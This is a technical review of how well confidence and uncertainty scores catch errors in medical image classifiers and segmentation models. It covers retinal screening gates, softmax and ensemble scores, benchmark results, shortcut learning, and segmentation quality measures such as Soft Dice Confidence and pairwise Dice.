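In the English data, MONA's sensitivity was 84.2% without the visits that human graders found ungradable and 75.2% with them. The lower figure treats every ungradable visit as one that the system should have flagged, whether or not the patient had the disease. It therefore measures how reliably the system sends patients to a human grader when they need one, which is arguably more useful for a triage system. Salongcay and colleagues also count ungradable eyes as referable, so their sensitivity of 86% is not directly comparable with results from a study that excludes such eyes.

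### The patients a gate rejects most often

Ungradable images come disproportionately from older people, so excluding them matters more than if they came from a random sample of patients. In the German study, the average age was 46.4 for patients with an AI result, 61.0 for those with unanalysable photographs and 63.9 for those without any photograph. Patients without an AI result also had smaller pupils, and the software could analyse photographs from only 32% of patients with a pupil under 3 mm. Of the patients whose cataract impaired the view of the right retina, 61% had unanalysable photographs.

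Age affects the English results in the same way. Including the ungradable visits lowered MONA's sensitivity from 90.2% to 87.4% for patients under 30, and from 76.2% to 59.1% for those aged 75 and over. EyeArt recognised most ungradable visits, and its sensitivity in the older group fell by less than one percentage point.

Patients with more serious disease may also be harder to photograph. Hunfeld and colleagues could not obtain a photograph from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. Accuracy calculated without these patients applies to a healthier group than the one in the clinic.

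The Philippine data show the same pattern. The AI rejected 528 eyes that human readers could grade, and 147 of them (27.8%) had referable disease, compared with about 19% of all the eyes that readers could grade. If nobody had followed up those rejections, the programme would have missed roughly 15% of the readable eyes with referable disease, in addition to any missed through diagnostic errors by the AI.

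Most people with an ungradable photograph turn out to have no retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first screening gave ungradable images. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. Another photograph is unlikely to show whether people in that last group have retinopathy, and the Scottish programme examines such patients with a slit lamp, a microscope that lets a clinician look into the eye directly.

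## Confidence scores for classifiers

Catching a wrong diagnosis on a clear image requires a confidence score for the diagnosis itself. Researchers developed most of these scores on everyday photographs. Some scores use only numbers the classifier already produces, while others require training more networks. On medical images, the scores that require extra training have rarely done much better than those that don't.

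### Scores from a single prediction

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the probabilities that the classifier gives to its *K* classes:

confidence = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ)

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

The entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability, so high entropy means low confidence.

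A breast ultrasound classifier that chooses between benign, malignant and normal might give one image probabilities of 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01, and another 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The second image is more reliable by maximum softmax but less reliable by entropy (0.95 against 0.74), because the first has almost no chance of being normal. A radiologist would probably worry more about the first image, with its near-even odds of cancer, so entropy does worse here. The choice seldom matters, though, because the two scores always rank cases identically when there are two classes, and in the ten-class photograph test of *ShiftGuard* their rank correlation rounded to 1.000.

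A bigger problem is that many medical classifiers report a disease at a probability well below 0.5, so as to miss fewer cases. With a threshold of 0.1, a probability of 0.12 gives "disease" with a softmax confidence of 0.12, while 0.08 gives "no disease" with a confidence of 0.92. Both cases are borderline. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measure confidence from the decision threshold *t* instead:

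margin = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − ln(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*))

The sign of the margin gives the decision and its size gives the confidence. In the example the margins are +0.20 and −0.25, so both cases get a low score.

### Scores from several predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network several times and averages the probabilities. The score is the maximum or entropy of the averaged probabilities, or the spread between runs. Bernhardt and colleagues used 10 runs and saw no notable gain from more. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on retinal photographs, used 50.

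A deep ensemble averages separately trained networks, each of which started from different random weights. Subtraction isolates how much the members disagree:

disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each member's prediction)

Suppose three networks each give one skin lesion a 0.60 probability of being malignant, and give a second lesion probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05. The average is 0.60 for both lesions, so the entropy of the average is also the same, 0.67. The networks' disagreement, measured as this entropy minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, is 0 for the first lesion and 0.37 for the second. Researchers call the doubt that the networks share aleatoric uncertainty and attribute it to the image. They call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty and attribute it to the model, which more training data might improve.

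The share of uncertainty attributed to the model depends heavily on the method. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) applied several methods to the same skin lesions. Disagreement made up 38.7% of the entropy with Monte Carlo dropout, 16.1% with an ensemble and 2.6% with DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of units. Telling a clinician that a case is "39% model uncertainty" would therefore be unwise.

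### Scores from the training cases

TrustScore compares a new image with the training images. It uses the network's embedding, the list of numbers in its next-to-last layer, and measures distances between these lists:

TrustScore = distance to the nearest training case of any other class ÷ distance to the nearest training case of the predicted class

In one example, a network calls a lesion benign, and the nearest benign case is at a distance of 4. The TrustScore is 6/4 = 1.5 if the nearest malignant case is at a distance of 6, and 2/4 = 0.5 if it is at a distance of 2. A value below 1 means that the lesion is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

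ConfidNet is a second network that takes the classifier's embedding and predicts the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier scores a chest X-ray 0.93 for pneumonia and 0.07 for no pneumonia, ConfidNet's training target is 0.93 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.07 if not. The maximum softmax probability is 0.93 in both cases. When a two-class classifier picks the more likely class, the target is above 0.5 for every right answer and below 0.5 for every wrong one, so a perfect ConfidNet would catch every error. The target is hard to learn because a classifier that fits its training images closely makes few errors on them, which leaves ConfidNet few errors to learn from.

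| Score | Access needed | Extra computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax, entropy | Class probabilities | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout layers, and control over how it runs | One run per sample |
| Deep ensemble | Several trained models, or the data and code to train them | Training and running every member |
| TrustScore | Embeddings and labelled training images | A search for near neighbours for each image |
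| ConfidNet | Embeddings and labelled training images | Training a second network, then running it on each image |

A hospital that buys a finished product often gets class probabilities at most, which leaves it with maximum softmax and entropy.

### The 2022 benchmark

Bernhardt and colleagues tested whether more complex scores are worth the extra effort. Five of their nine scores were maximum softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, TrustScore and ConfidNet. The other four were DOCTOR, which uses the sum of the squared probabilities; the Laplace approximation and SWAG, which average over plausible alternative network weights; and DUQ, which uses the distance to the centre of each class. The table lists the six datasets and the performance of the basic classifier and of a three-member ensemble, measured by accuracy for the tasks with several classes and by diagnostic AUROC for the two yes-or-no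 tasks.

| Dataset | Task | Single model | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OrganAMNIST | Name one of 11 organs in a CT slice | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| PathMNIST | Sort colon tissue into 9 classes | 0.838 | 0.853 |
| TissueMNIST | Sort kidney cells into 8 classes | 0.663 | 0.682 |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound: normal, benign or malignant | 0.740 | 0.742 |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Chest X-ray: pneumonia or not | 0.871 | 0.877 |
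| EyePACS | Retinal photograph: sight-threatening disease or not | 0.899 | 0.918 |

The comparison kept the model as constant as the methods allowed. Every score used the same network design, and every network was trained with dropout, though only Monte Carlo dropout kept it on after training. In some earlier comparisons, the softmax baseline used a network trained without dropout, so an apparent advantage of Monte Carlo dropout could have come from the training. The control is limited because ensembles, SWAG and DUQ are inherently different models. DUQ in particular trained badly on two datasets and reached only 56.1% accuracy on breast ultrasound.

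No method was consistently better than maximum softmax at separating right answers from wrong ones. This included ensembles, although they gave more accurate diagnoses on all six datasets. The result held when Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out the three methods that took too much compute to retrain. TrustScore did clearly worse than softmax on TissueMNIST and RSNA Pneumonia, where the embeddings of different classes overlapped, making the nearest neighbour an unreliable indicator of the correct class.

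Failure AUROC exceeded 0.75 on every dataset, so the scores carried some usable signal on every task. But at a threshold that raised a false alarm on 20% of correct answers, the share of errors missed was very high on most datasets. The two results are compatible because, if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, about 46% of errors are missed at that false-alarm rate when failure AUROC is 0.75, and 27% when it is 0.85. For 1,000 images, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and a failure AUROC of 0.75, a clinician would reread 180 correct answers to catch 54 errors, and the other 46 errors would go unflagged.

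The benchmark covered only images similar to the training data, and three of its datasets consist of thumbnails 28 pixels wide. It is also four years old.

### What later benchmarks changed

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) added images from new hospitals, new microscopy batches and lesion types absent from the training data. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100 for three of their scores.

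| Test images | Maximum softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, familiar sources | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Cell microscopy, familiar batches | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 |
| Lung nodules, familiar types | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 |
| Lung nodules, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 |
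| Skin lesions, familiar types | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 |
| Skin lesions, new types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 |

Monte Carlo dropout has a small edge, part of which may come from more accurate predictions, since AURC depends on accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks errors. The change of data matters far more than the choice of score. On unfamiliar skin lesions, the average error rate among accepted cases was about one half, no better than guessing between benign and malignant. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores reliably prevents silent failures.

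A confidence score that did well at one site could do badly at another. A method that learns its own confidence output did best on skin images from a New York cancer centre but fell behind other methods on images from a Barcelona hospital. Monte Carlo dropout made results worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. Good results at one hospital are therefore weak evidence that a score will work at another.

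The skin study by Koole and colleagues pooled images from 18 sources and tested on 5,920 of them. For telling malignant from non-malignant lesions, failure AUROC was 0.881 with plain softmax, 0.889 with a five-member ensemble and 0.877 with Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble had a clearer advantage in calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.013 against 0.035. The methods tended to rank lesions similarly by uncertainty, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.91. Deferring the 20% of lesions with the highest ensemble entropy cut the error rate from 7.4% overall to 2.5% among the rest. About 118 of the roughly 438 errors, or around a quarter, remained among the accepted lesions.

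Jebeli and colleagues assembled more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets and again found that no method was always best. The most striking gain came from test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for randomly altered copies of an image. With 20 copies, it lowered AURC for glaucoma from 0.078 to 0.042 in a general-purpose network. But in a network pretrained on retinal photographs, it also lowered the diagnostic AUROC for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, from 0.883 to 0.810. Their ensembles did poorly, but the members differed only in the final layer, so this is a weaker test of ensembles than Bernhardt's.

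In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) use everyday photographs to offer an explanation for the scarcity of gains. Training pushes the classes apart in the embedding, and the final layer turns that separation into probabilities. A distance between classes, like the one TrustScore uses, therefore mostly repeats what softmax already contains. Shin and Kim removed the directions that separate the classes and measured how typical the rest of an image's embedding was for its predicted class. Adding this measure to softmax helped in nearly every test, though in two versions of one network it raised failure AUROC by only 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points. *ShiftGuard*, which added a simpler feature distance to confidence and entropy, detected errors less well than confidence alone.

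*SpatialUQ* (2026) contradicts the case for plain softmax. On 25,596 chest X-rays, it reports a failure AUROC of 0.401 for softmax confidence, 0.177 for entropy and 0.813 for a five-member ensemble. The entropy result means that the score mostly ranks cases in the wrong order, and reversing it would give 0.823, slightly better than the ensemble. *SpatialUQ* attributes the problem to training choices, including one that gives rare findings extra weight. It also fixes the failure rate at 25%, which suggests that its failures are the worst quarter of outputs by some measure, not simply the wrong diagnoses. Chapagai and colleagues used the same public X-ray collection and network design but counted wrong findings as failures, and got 0.646 for the margin. Softmax is still the sensible default in 2026, but a hospital has to check on labelled cases that lower confidence corresponds to more failures.

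### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

Softmax confidence reflects how strongly an image's features indicate one class, given the training data. If those features are misleading, the confidence is misleading too.

A common cause of confident errors is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies a disease in the training images without being part of it. Koole and colleagues noticed that the non-malignant lesions with the lowest entropy almost all had a measurement marker beside them. The network seems to have learned to associate markers with benign lesions. Clinicians place markers beside lesions they think worth measuring, so the network could confidently classify a marked melanoma as benign. Koole and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

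Chest drains are a similar shortcut for classifiers that read chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a drain, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that many positive images in a widely used public collection show a drain. A classifier that learns to recognise drains would do well on treated patients but could give a confident negative result for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

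Extra models do not help if they all learned the same shortcut. Koole and colleagues counted how many of four other methods misclassified each lesion. Average entropy rose with this number up to three, then fell for lesions that all four misclassified. If only the highest-entropy cases were sent to a clinician, many of these lesions would be missed.

Models can also be confident when they miss subtle disease. *Aggregate Accuracy* tested models that answer written questions about images, using 432 X-rays in which radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax. One model, MedGemma, found 39.6% of the smallest pneumothoraces and 54.9% of the largest. Three others found none, even among the 144 largest. One of these three, Qwen, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.026 on X-rays with a pneumothorax, so it was nearly certain of the wrong answer. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion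 Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) traces one cause to the embeddings of large pretrained networks. Softmax, TrustScore and ConfidNet all depend on the embedding, so none of them can recover a small lesion that leaves no trace in it.

Disease frequencies and labels also differ between collections. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied cross-sectional retinal scans. Drusen cases, which show small deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases. Correcting the outputs for the true frequencies, without retraining, raised the average share recognised across their networks from 14% to 53%.

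Some confident errors may be correct answers with wrong labels. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used software to extract the labels for its chest X-ray collection from radiologists' reports. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on this collection, then tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi that panels of radiologists had labelled. On the ten comparable findings in Hanoi, average diagnostic AUROC was higher than at the training hospital (0.893 against 0.829 for one network). The researchers take this as a sign that the Hanoi labels are cleaner.

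Even with good labels, the confidence signal was modest. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false positives, and the margin separated true from false ones with a failure AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's findings reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. The margin was better at detecting missed findings, with a failure AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84. Chapagai and colleagues also tested heatmaps that mark the image regions behind each answer, since clinicians might hope to recognise errors by their location. When they tuned an error detector at the training hospital, adding a measure of how far the heatmap concentrated on the chest raised failure AUROC by at most 0.011. Retuning the detector on labelled cases from the new hospitals brought gains of up to 0.052 for missed findings but did not improve the detection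 of false findings, which usually had heatmaps in plausible places.

### Confidence on errors at a new hospital

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how confident chest X-ray classifiers are when they are wrong. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to recognise pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) using 191,027 images from CheXpert, Stanford's public collection. They tested both on 202 CheXpert images and 1,835 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system.

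They also tried temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration. It divides the network's raw output *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*/*T*))

A *T* above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues chose *T* using the 202 CheXpert images and applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR, as a hospital without its own labelled images would have to do.

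| Network and finding | Diagnostic AUROC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Confidence on errors, before scaling | Confidence on errors, after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

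The errors at the new hospital had an average confidence between 0.70 and 0.83, and scaling raised it in all four cases. Expected calibration error barely changed, so a developer who checked only that metric would have missed the increase.

The rise is not very surprising, because all four values of *T* were between 0.74 and 0.82, and any *T* below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. With *T* = 0.746, the confidence for a raw output of 2 rises from 0.88 to 0.94. Scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the practical harm arises when a clinician reads the number or a fixed rule such as "accept above 0.9" is applied to it. The values of *T* also rest on very little evidence. At the 3.5% frequency that Zhang and colleagues give for CheXpert, about seven of the 202 images would show a pneumothorax.

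The study does not report average confidence on correct answers, so it is unclear how well a threshold would have separated correct answers from errors. The labels may also account for some of the errors, because Zhang and colleagues counted findings marked "uncertain" as positive in training but excluded such cases from the test on MIMIC-CXR.

Zhang and colleagues examined heatmaps of DenseNet-121's most confident answers to find out why it lost more accuracy on pneumothorax. In 15 of 18 correct detections the heatmap centred on the upper right lung, and all 8 confident false alarms had the same pattern. They suspect the model learned a shortcut, because inserting a catheter into a vein on the right side can cause a pneumothorax there, and such cases may be common at Stanford. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on heatmaps of 26 images, and Chapagai and colleagues found heatmaps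 to be a poor guide to errors.

### Altering the image to expose confident errors

If softmax cannot reveal a confident error, a small change to the image might. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotate each chest X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. They pass the original and the four copies through RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, and add up how far the embedding moves:

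sensitivity score = sum over the four rotations of |embedding of the rotated image − embedding of the original|

The score can be computed without diagnostic labels. It measures RAD-DINO's response to an image, which may differ from the diagnostic network's response. Because the score does not depend on the classifier, one score per image can be used with every classifier.

Shu and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, with separate patients for training, validation and testing. They divided the 42,918 test images into four groups using quartile limits from the validation set, and tested three classifiers on four findings. The table shows the results for pneumothorax with the classifier built on RAD-DINO itself. For sensitivity and diagnostic AUROC, they resampled the groups so that each had the same share of patients with the disease.

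| Group | Sensitivity | Diagnostic AUROC | Average confidence, all images | Average confidence, images with pneumothorax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most stable | 82.9% | 0.841 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| Fairly stable | 81.4% | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Fairly unstable | 72.1% | 0.859 | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| Least stable | 53.5% | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.781 |

The classifier missed nearly half of the pneumothoraces in the least stable group, where its average confidence was highest. Shu and colleagues call these misses overconfident failures and propose sending the least stable images to a clinician.

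The results support a weaker claim, because most images in the least stable group show no pneumothorax and high confidence in correct negatives raises the average. For images that do show one, average confidence was slightly lower than in the stable groups. That average combines detected and missed cases, and confidence in the missed cases may have been no higher than usual. Diagnostic AUROC was highest in the least stable group, so the classifier ranked its patients well, and lowering the decision threshold for unstable images might catch many of the missed cases without a clinician. Patients in the least stable group were on average 11 years younger than those in the most stable group, which suggests that the score partly reflects patient characteristics.

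Shu and colleagues did not calculate failure AUROC or check whether their score catches errors that softmax misses. Kalita and Singh compared a related score with softmax. They applied six mild changes to each image, such as a 2-degree rotation, slight blur and added noise, and recorded how often the diagnosis stayed the same and how much the confidence varied. On retinal scans, this consistency score reached a failure AUROC of 0.693, against 0.778 for softmax. It did worse than softmax on average in every family of networks they tried, and it needed seven runs per image instead of one.

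A change can flip the diagnosis only if the gap between the network's two highest raw outputs is no larger than √2 times the distance the outputs move. At a given gap, the outputs moved almost the same distance for right and wrong answers. The diagnoses that flip are therefore mainly those with a small gap, which already have low softmax confidence.

The exception was everyday photographs with added noise, where softmax confidence was badly inflated and the consistency score beat the gap between raw outputs by 0.05 to 0.11 in failure AUROC. Combining consistency with confidence gave a worthwhile improvement only when Kalita and Singh tuned the combination on labelled noisy images, which a hospital with a new scanner is unlikely to have. Their result does not refute the chest X-ray method, because they measured changes in the classifier's own output and used much smaller rotations. But given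 their result, a drop in sensitivity among unstable images is not enough to show that the method finds errors softmax confidence would miss.

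## Disagreement and pixel uncertainty in segmentation

An uncertainty map shows how uncertain a segmentation model's prediction is at each pixel. Uncertainty is usually highest along the edges of an organ or lesion. Reducing the map to one score per scan can discard most of its information if the method is poor.

### How a map becomes one number

Most uncertainty maps show each pixel's entropy, which depends on the probability *p* that the pixel belongs to the lesion. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and 1 when *p* is 0.5. The probability can come from one network or be averaged over an ensemble or repeated runs with dropout.

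Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, combined both kinds of averaging on MRI scans. They trained five networks, ran each one 30 times with dropout on, and computed each pixel's entropy from the 150 predictions. Each scan's score was its average entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They chose a threshold of 0.52 at one hospital and applied it to 50 patients from two others. They report that it flagged 84.3% of the segmentations with a Dice score below 0.80. No fraction of 50 or fewer patients rounds to 84.3%, so the figure may be based on slices or be an average of several results. They excluded 18 patients with very small lesions, which are hard to outline.

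A threshold strict enough to catch failures can create a lot of work. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) tested uncertainty scores on outlines of the hippocampus, a small brain structure involved in memory. Rejecting the most uncertain outlines removed 35% of all outlines when the score was entropy, and about 26% when it was variance or disagreement between ensemble members.

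A plain average also makes large objects look more uncertain, because they have longer borders. For example, suppose a model marks a square lesion in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, and the entropy is 0 everywhere except in the outermost ring of the square, where *p* is 0.5 and the entropy is 1. A square 10 pixels wide has 36 pixels in its ring, so the average entropy of the image is 36 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0036. A square 40 pixels wide has 156, which gives 0.0156, more than four times as much. But the larger outline is probably more accurate. If half the ring in each square is really healthy tissue, the Dice score is 0.90 for the small square and 0.975 for the large one, so a clinic that reviewed the scan with the higher average entropy would be checking the better segmentation.

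The background also distorts the average confidence. In the multiple sclerosis scans that Borges and colleagues used, lesions fill only 0.1% to 0.2% of the volume, so the average mostly reflects the model's confidence in the background. They also show two retinal photographs in which the worse outline has the higher average confidence because the model classified the background confidently.

### Alternatives to the plain average

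One remedy is to leave out the borders. Zenk and colleagues removed a four-pixel band along the predicted outline and averaged the rest. Both squares in the example then score 0, so the large one no longer looks worse, but a lesion only a few pixels across may lie entirely inside the band. Results from *IMPACT-Seg* support the idea of leaving out borders. The study's failure AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 came from disagreement inside the predicted structure, while disagreement in a band at the border reached only 0.83 to 0.87.

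Another option is to score the map by its worst patch. The software slides a 10-by-10-pixel window over the map and keeps the highest average. This gives 0.36 for the small square and 0.19 for the large one, which ranks them correctly. But a single patch of ambiguous tissue can then determine the score for a whole scan.

*Better than Average* describes a flaw in averaging uncertainty only over pixels above a fixed threshold. The score can fall when a pixel's uncertainty rises. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, two pixels with uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.9, because only the first counts. If the second pixel's uncertainty rises to 0.6, both count and the score falls to 0.75.

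*Better than Average* compared these and other summaries in ten tests. The summary that detected failures best was an average over only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the model had marked as foreground. The plain average came last. A combined score did nearly as well as the best summary. It learns which values of several summaries normally occur together on familiar images, then flags maps with an unusual combination. Only four of the ten tests used real medical images. The others used synthetic tissue, worms, crops and street scenes.

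A regression can also learn the summary from examples. Zenk and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the Dice score from five features:

- average confidence in the predicted foreground
- average confidence in the background
- average confidence along the border
- the share of the image that the model marked
- the number of separate pieces in the mask

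These did at least as well as a much larger set of texture and shape measurements. The method needs enough labelled cases, and it failed badly on a prostate task with only 26 training patients.

*Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) uses the mask's volume instead. It removes the voxels (3D pixels) with an uncertainty above 0.9, then those above 0.8, and so on, and measures how quickly the mask shrinks. If the model is confident, the mask keeps most of its volume, even if the mask is wrong.

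### Soft Dice Confidence

Apart from the regression, none of these summaries estimates the Dice score itself. Soft Dice Confidence (SDC), proposed by Borges and colleagues, does so with a single model and no extra training. It uses the Dice formula with the model's own probabilities in place of the unknown reference:

SDC = 2 × (sum of *p* over the marked pixels) ÷ (sum of *p* over all pixels + number of marked pixels)

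In the small square, 64 pixels have a probability of 1 and 36 have 0.5, so the probabilities sum to 82 and SDC is 2 × 82 ÷ (82 + 100) = 0.90. For the large square, SDC is 0.975. Both values match the Dice scores above, and confidently classified background does not affect either value.

The ideal score would be the expected Dice, which averages the Dice score over every possible reference mask, weighted by each mask's probability. Even an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks, so nobody can compute this directly. Borges and colleagues show that SDC comes within 1% of the ideal once the probabilities of the marked pixels add up to more than about 17. They assume that the pixels are independent and the probabilities are correct. Neither assumption is quite true in practice; for example, neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together.

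The table shows AURC for the same segmentations ranked in four ways.

| Test images | Average confidence | Worst patch | SDC | Perfect ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| Breast cancer, ultrasound | 0.341 | 0.329 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Skin cancer, photographs | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| Multiple sclerosis, familiar sources | 0.414 | 0.408 | 0.282 | 0.262 |
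| Multiple sclerosis, new source | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.338 | 0.330 |
| Optic cup, familiar source | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| Optic cup, new sources | 0.270 | 0.220 | 0.146 | 0.119 |
| Polyps, familiar sources | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Polyps, new sources | 0.129 | 0.103 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

SDC was clearly better than the simple summaries in every case, though a random forest trained on half of the test images matched it on some tasks. On images from new sources, SDC could keep the average error as low as on familiar images while accepting 64% of the multiple sclerosis scans, 61% of the polyp images and 22% of the optic cup images. Average confidence could not keep the error that low, however few images it accepted. The new multiple sclerosis set has only 25 scans, so the 64% figure is very uncertain.

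SDC can still miss a dangerous error. If a model outlines one tumour well but gives a second tumour a probability near 0, the second adds almost nothing to the formula and SDC stays high. SDC is also 0, its worst possible value, when a model marks nothing at all, so a screening programme would end up reviewing almost every healthy patient. Borges and colleagues treat deciding whether a lesion is present as a separate task, and SDC makes most sense for patients already known to have one.

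### Pairwise Dice

With several segmentations of the same scan, software can compare the masks directly and skip the uncertainty map. The masks can come from an ensemble or from repeated runs with dropout. *M* masks form *M*(*M* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so five masks give ten comparisons:

pairwise Dice = (sum of the Dice scores of all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

Suppose three networks outline a tumour. Masks A and B each contain 100 voxels and mask C contains 60.

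| Pair | Shared voxels | Dice score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 90 | 2 × 90 ÷ 200 = 0.90 |
| A and C | 56 | 2 × 56 ÷ 160 = 0.70 |
| B and C | 48 | 2 × 48 ÷ 160 = 0.60 |

The average is 0.73. Like SDC, this score excludes the background and measures border differences relative to the size of the object. It is on the same scale as the true Dice score but may be far from it, since three networks can segment the same wrong tissue identically.

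*OpenBrain* (2026), a collection of automatically labelled brain scans, uses a stricter measure, the 25th percentile of the pairwise scores, because an average over many brain regions can hide a few bad ones. It also measures how much the predicted volumes vary, which can reveal differences in size between masks that lie in roughly the same place.

Empty masks also need a rule. When no network marks anything, setting pairwise Dice to 1 accepts the result even if all the networks missed a lesion, and setting it to 0 flags the result even if the patient is healthy.

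### How the methods compare

Zenk and colleagues compared pairwise Dice with other methods on one simplified 2D task and five 3D tasks. They wanted realistic failures, so most of the test sets include scans that differ from the training data.

| Task | Training cases | Test cases | What differs in the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain tumour, 2D MRI | 939 | 313, each in 5 versions | Artificial distortions in 4 versions |
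| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 450 | Scanners from three other makers |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 92 | Other hospitals |
| Covid-19 lesions, CT | 160 | 109 | Other hospitals |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | Nothing, but many cases are hard |

All the segmentation models were U-Nets, a standard design. Each ensemble had five members, and dropout produced ten masks per scan, or five for the kidney task. Zenk and colleagues repeated each experiment with five different splits of the training data. The table gives the average AURC multiplied by 100.

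| Model and score | Brain, 2D | Brain | Heart | Prostate | Covid-19 | Kidney |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network, average entropy | 15.1 | 20.1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 16.1 |
| Single network, borders ignored | 14.8 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 26.9 | 35.0 | 14.8 |
| Single network, worst patch | 14.1 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 14.0 |
| Single network, regression on five features | 10.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 38.8 | 27.2 | 11.5 |
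| Ensemble, average entropy | 8.9 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 23.4 | 33.1 | 14.3 |
| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 8.1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 7.6 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 8.4 |

Ensemble pairwise Dice had the lowest AURC on all six tasks. Its largest advantage over a single network's average entropy was 0.125, on Covid-19 lesions, which means the accepted outlines' Dice score, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.125 higher. Zenk and colleagues mention a gap above 0.1 for kidney tumours, but the averages in their table give 0.077. A single network's average entropy was clearly better than random ordering only on the heart and prostate tasks.

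Part of the gain comes from the ensemble's more accurate outlines, which are the same in both ensemble rows. On kidney tumours, switching from one network to an ensemble lowered AURC from 16.1 to 14.3, and switching from average entropy to pairwise Dice lowered it to 8.4, so most of the improvement came from the score. On the prostate task, nearly all of the improvement came from the ensemble, and pairwise Dice lowered AURC by only another 0.4.

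Dropout with pairwise Dice was a close second and requires training only one network. The comparison also covered three methods that score the whole image or mask without a pixel map. A network trained to predict the Dice score often came third, while measuring distance from the training data and modeling normal mask shapes gave less consistent results.

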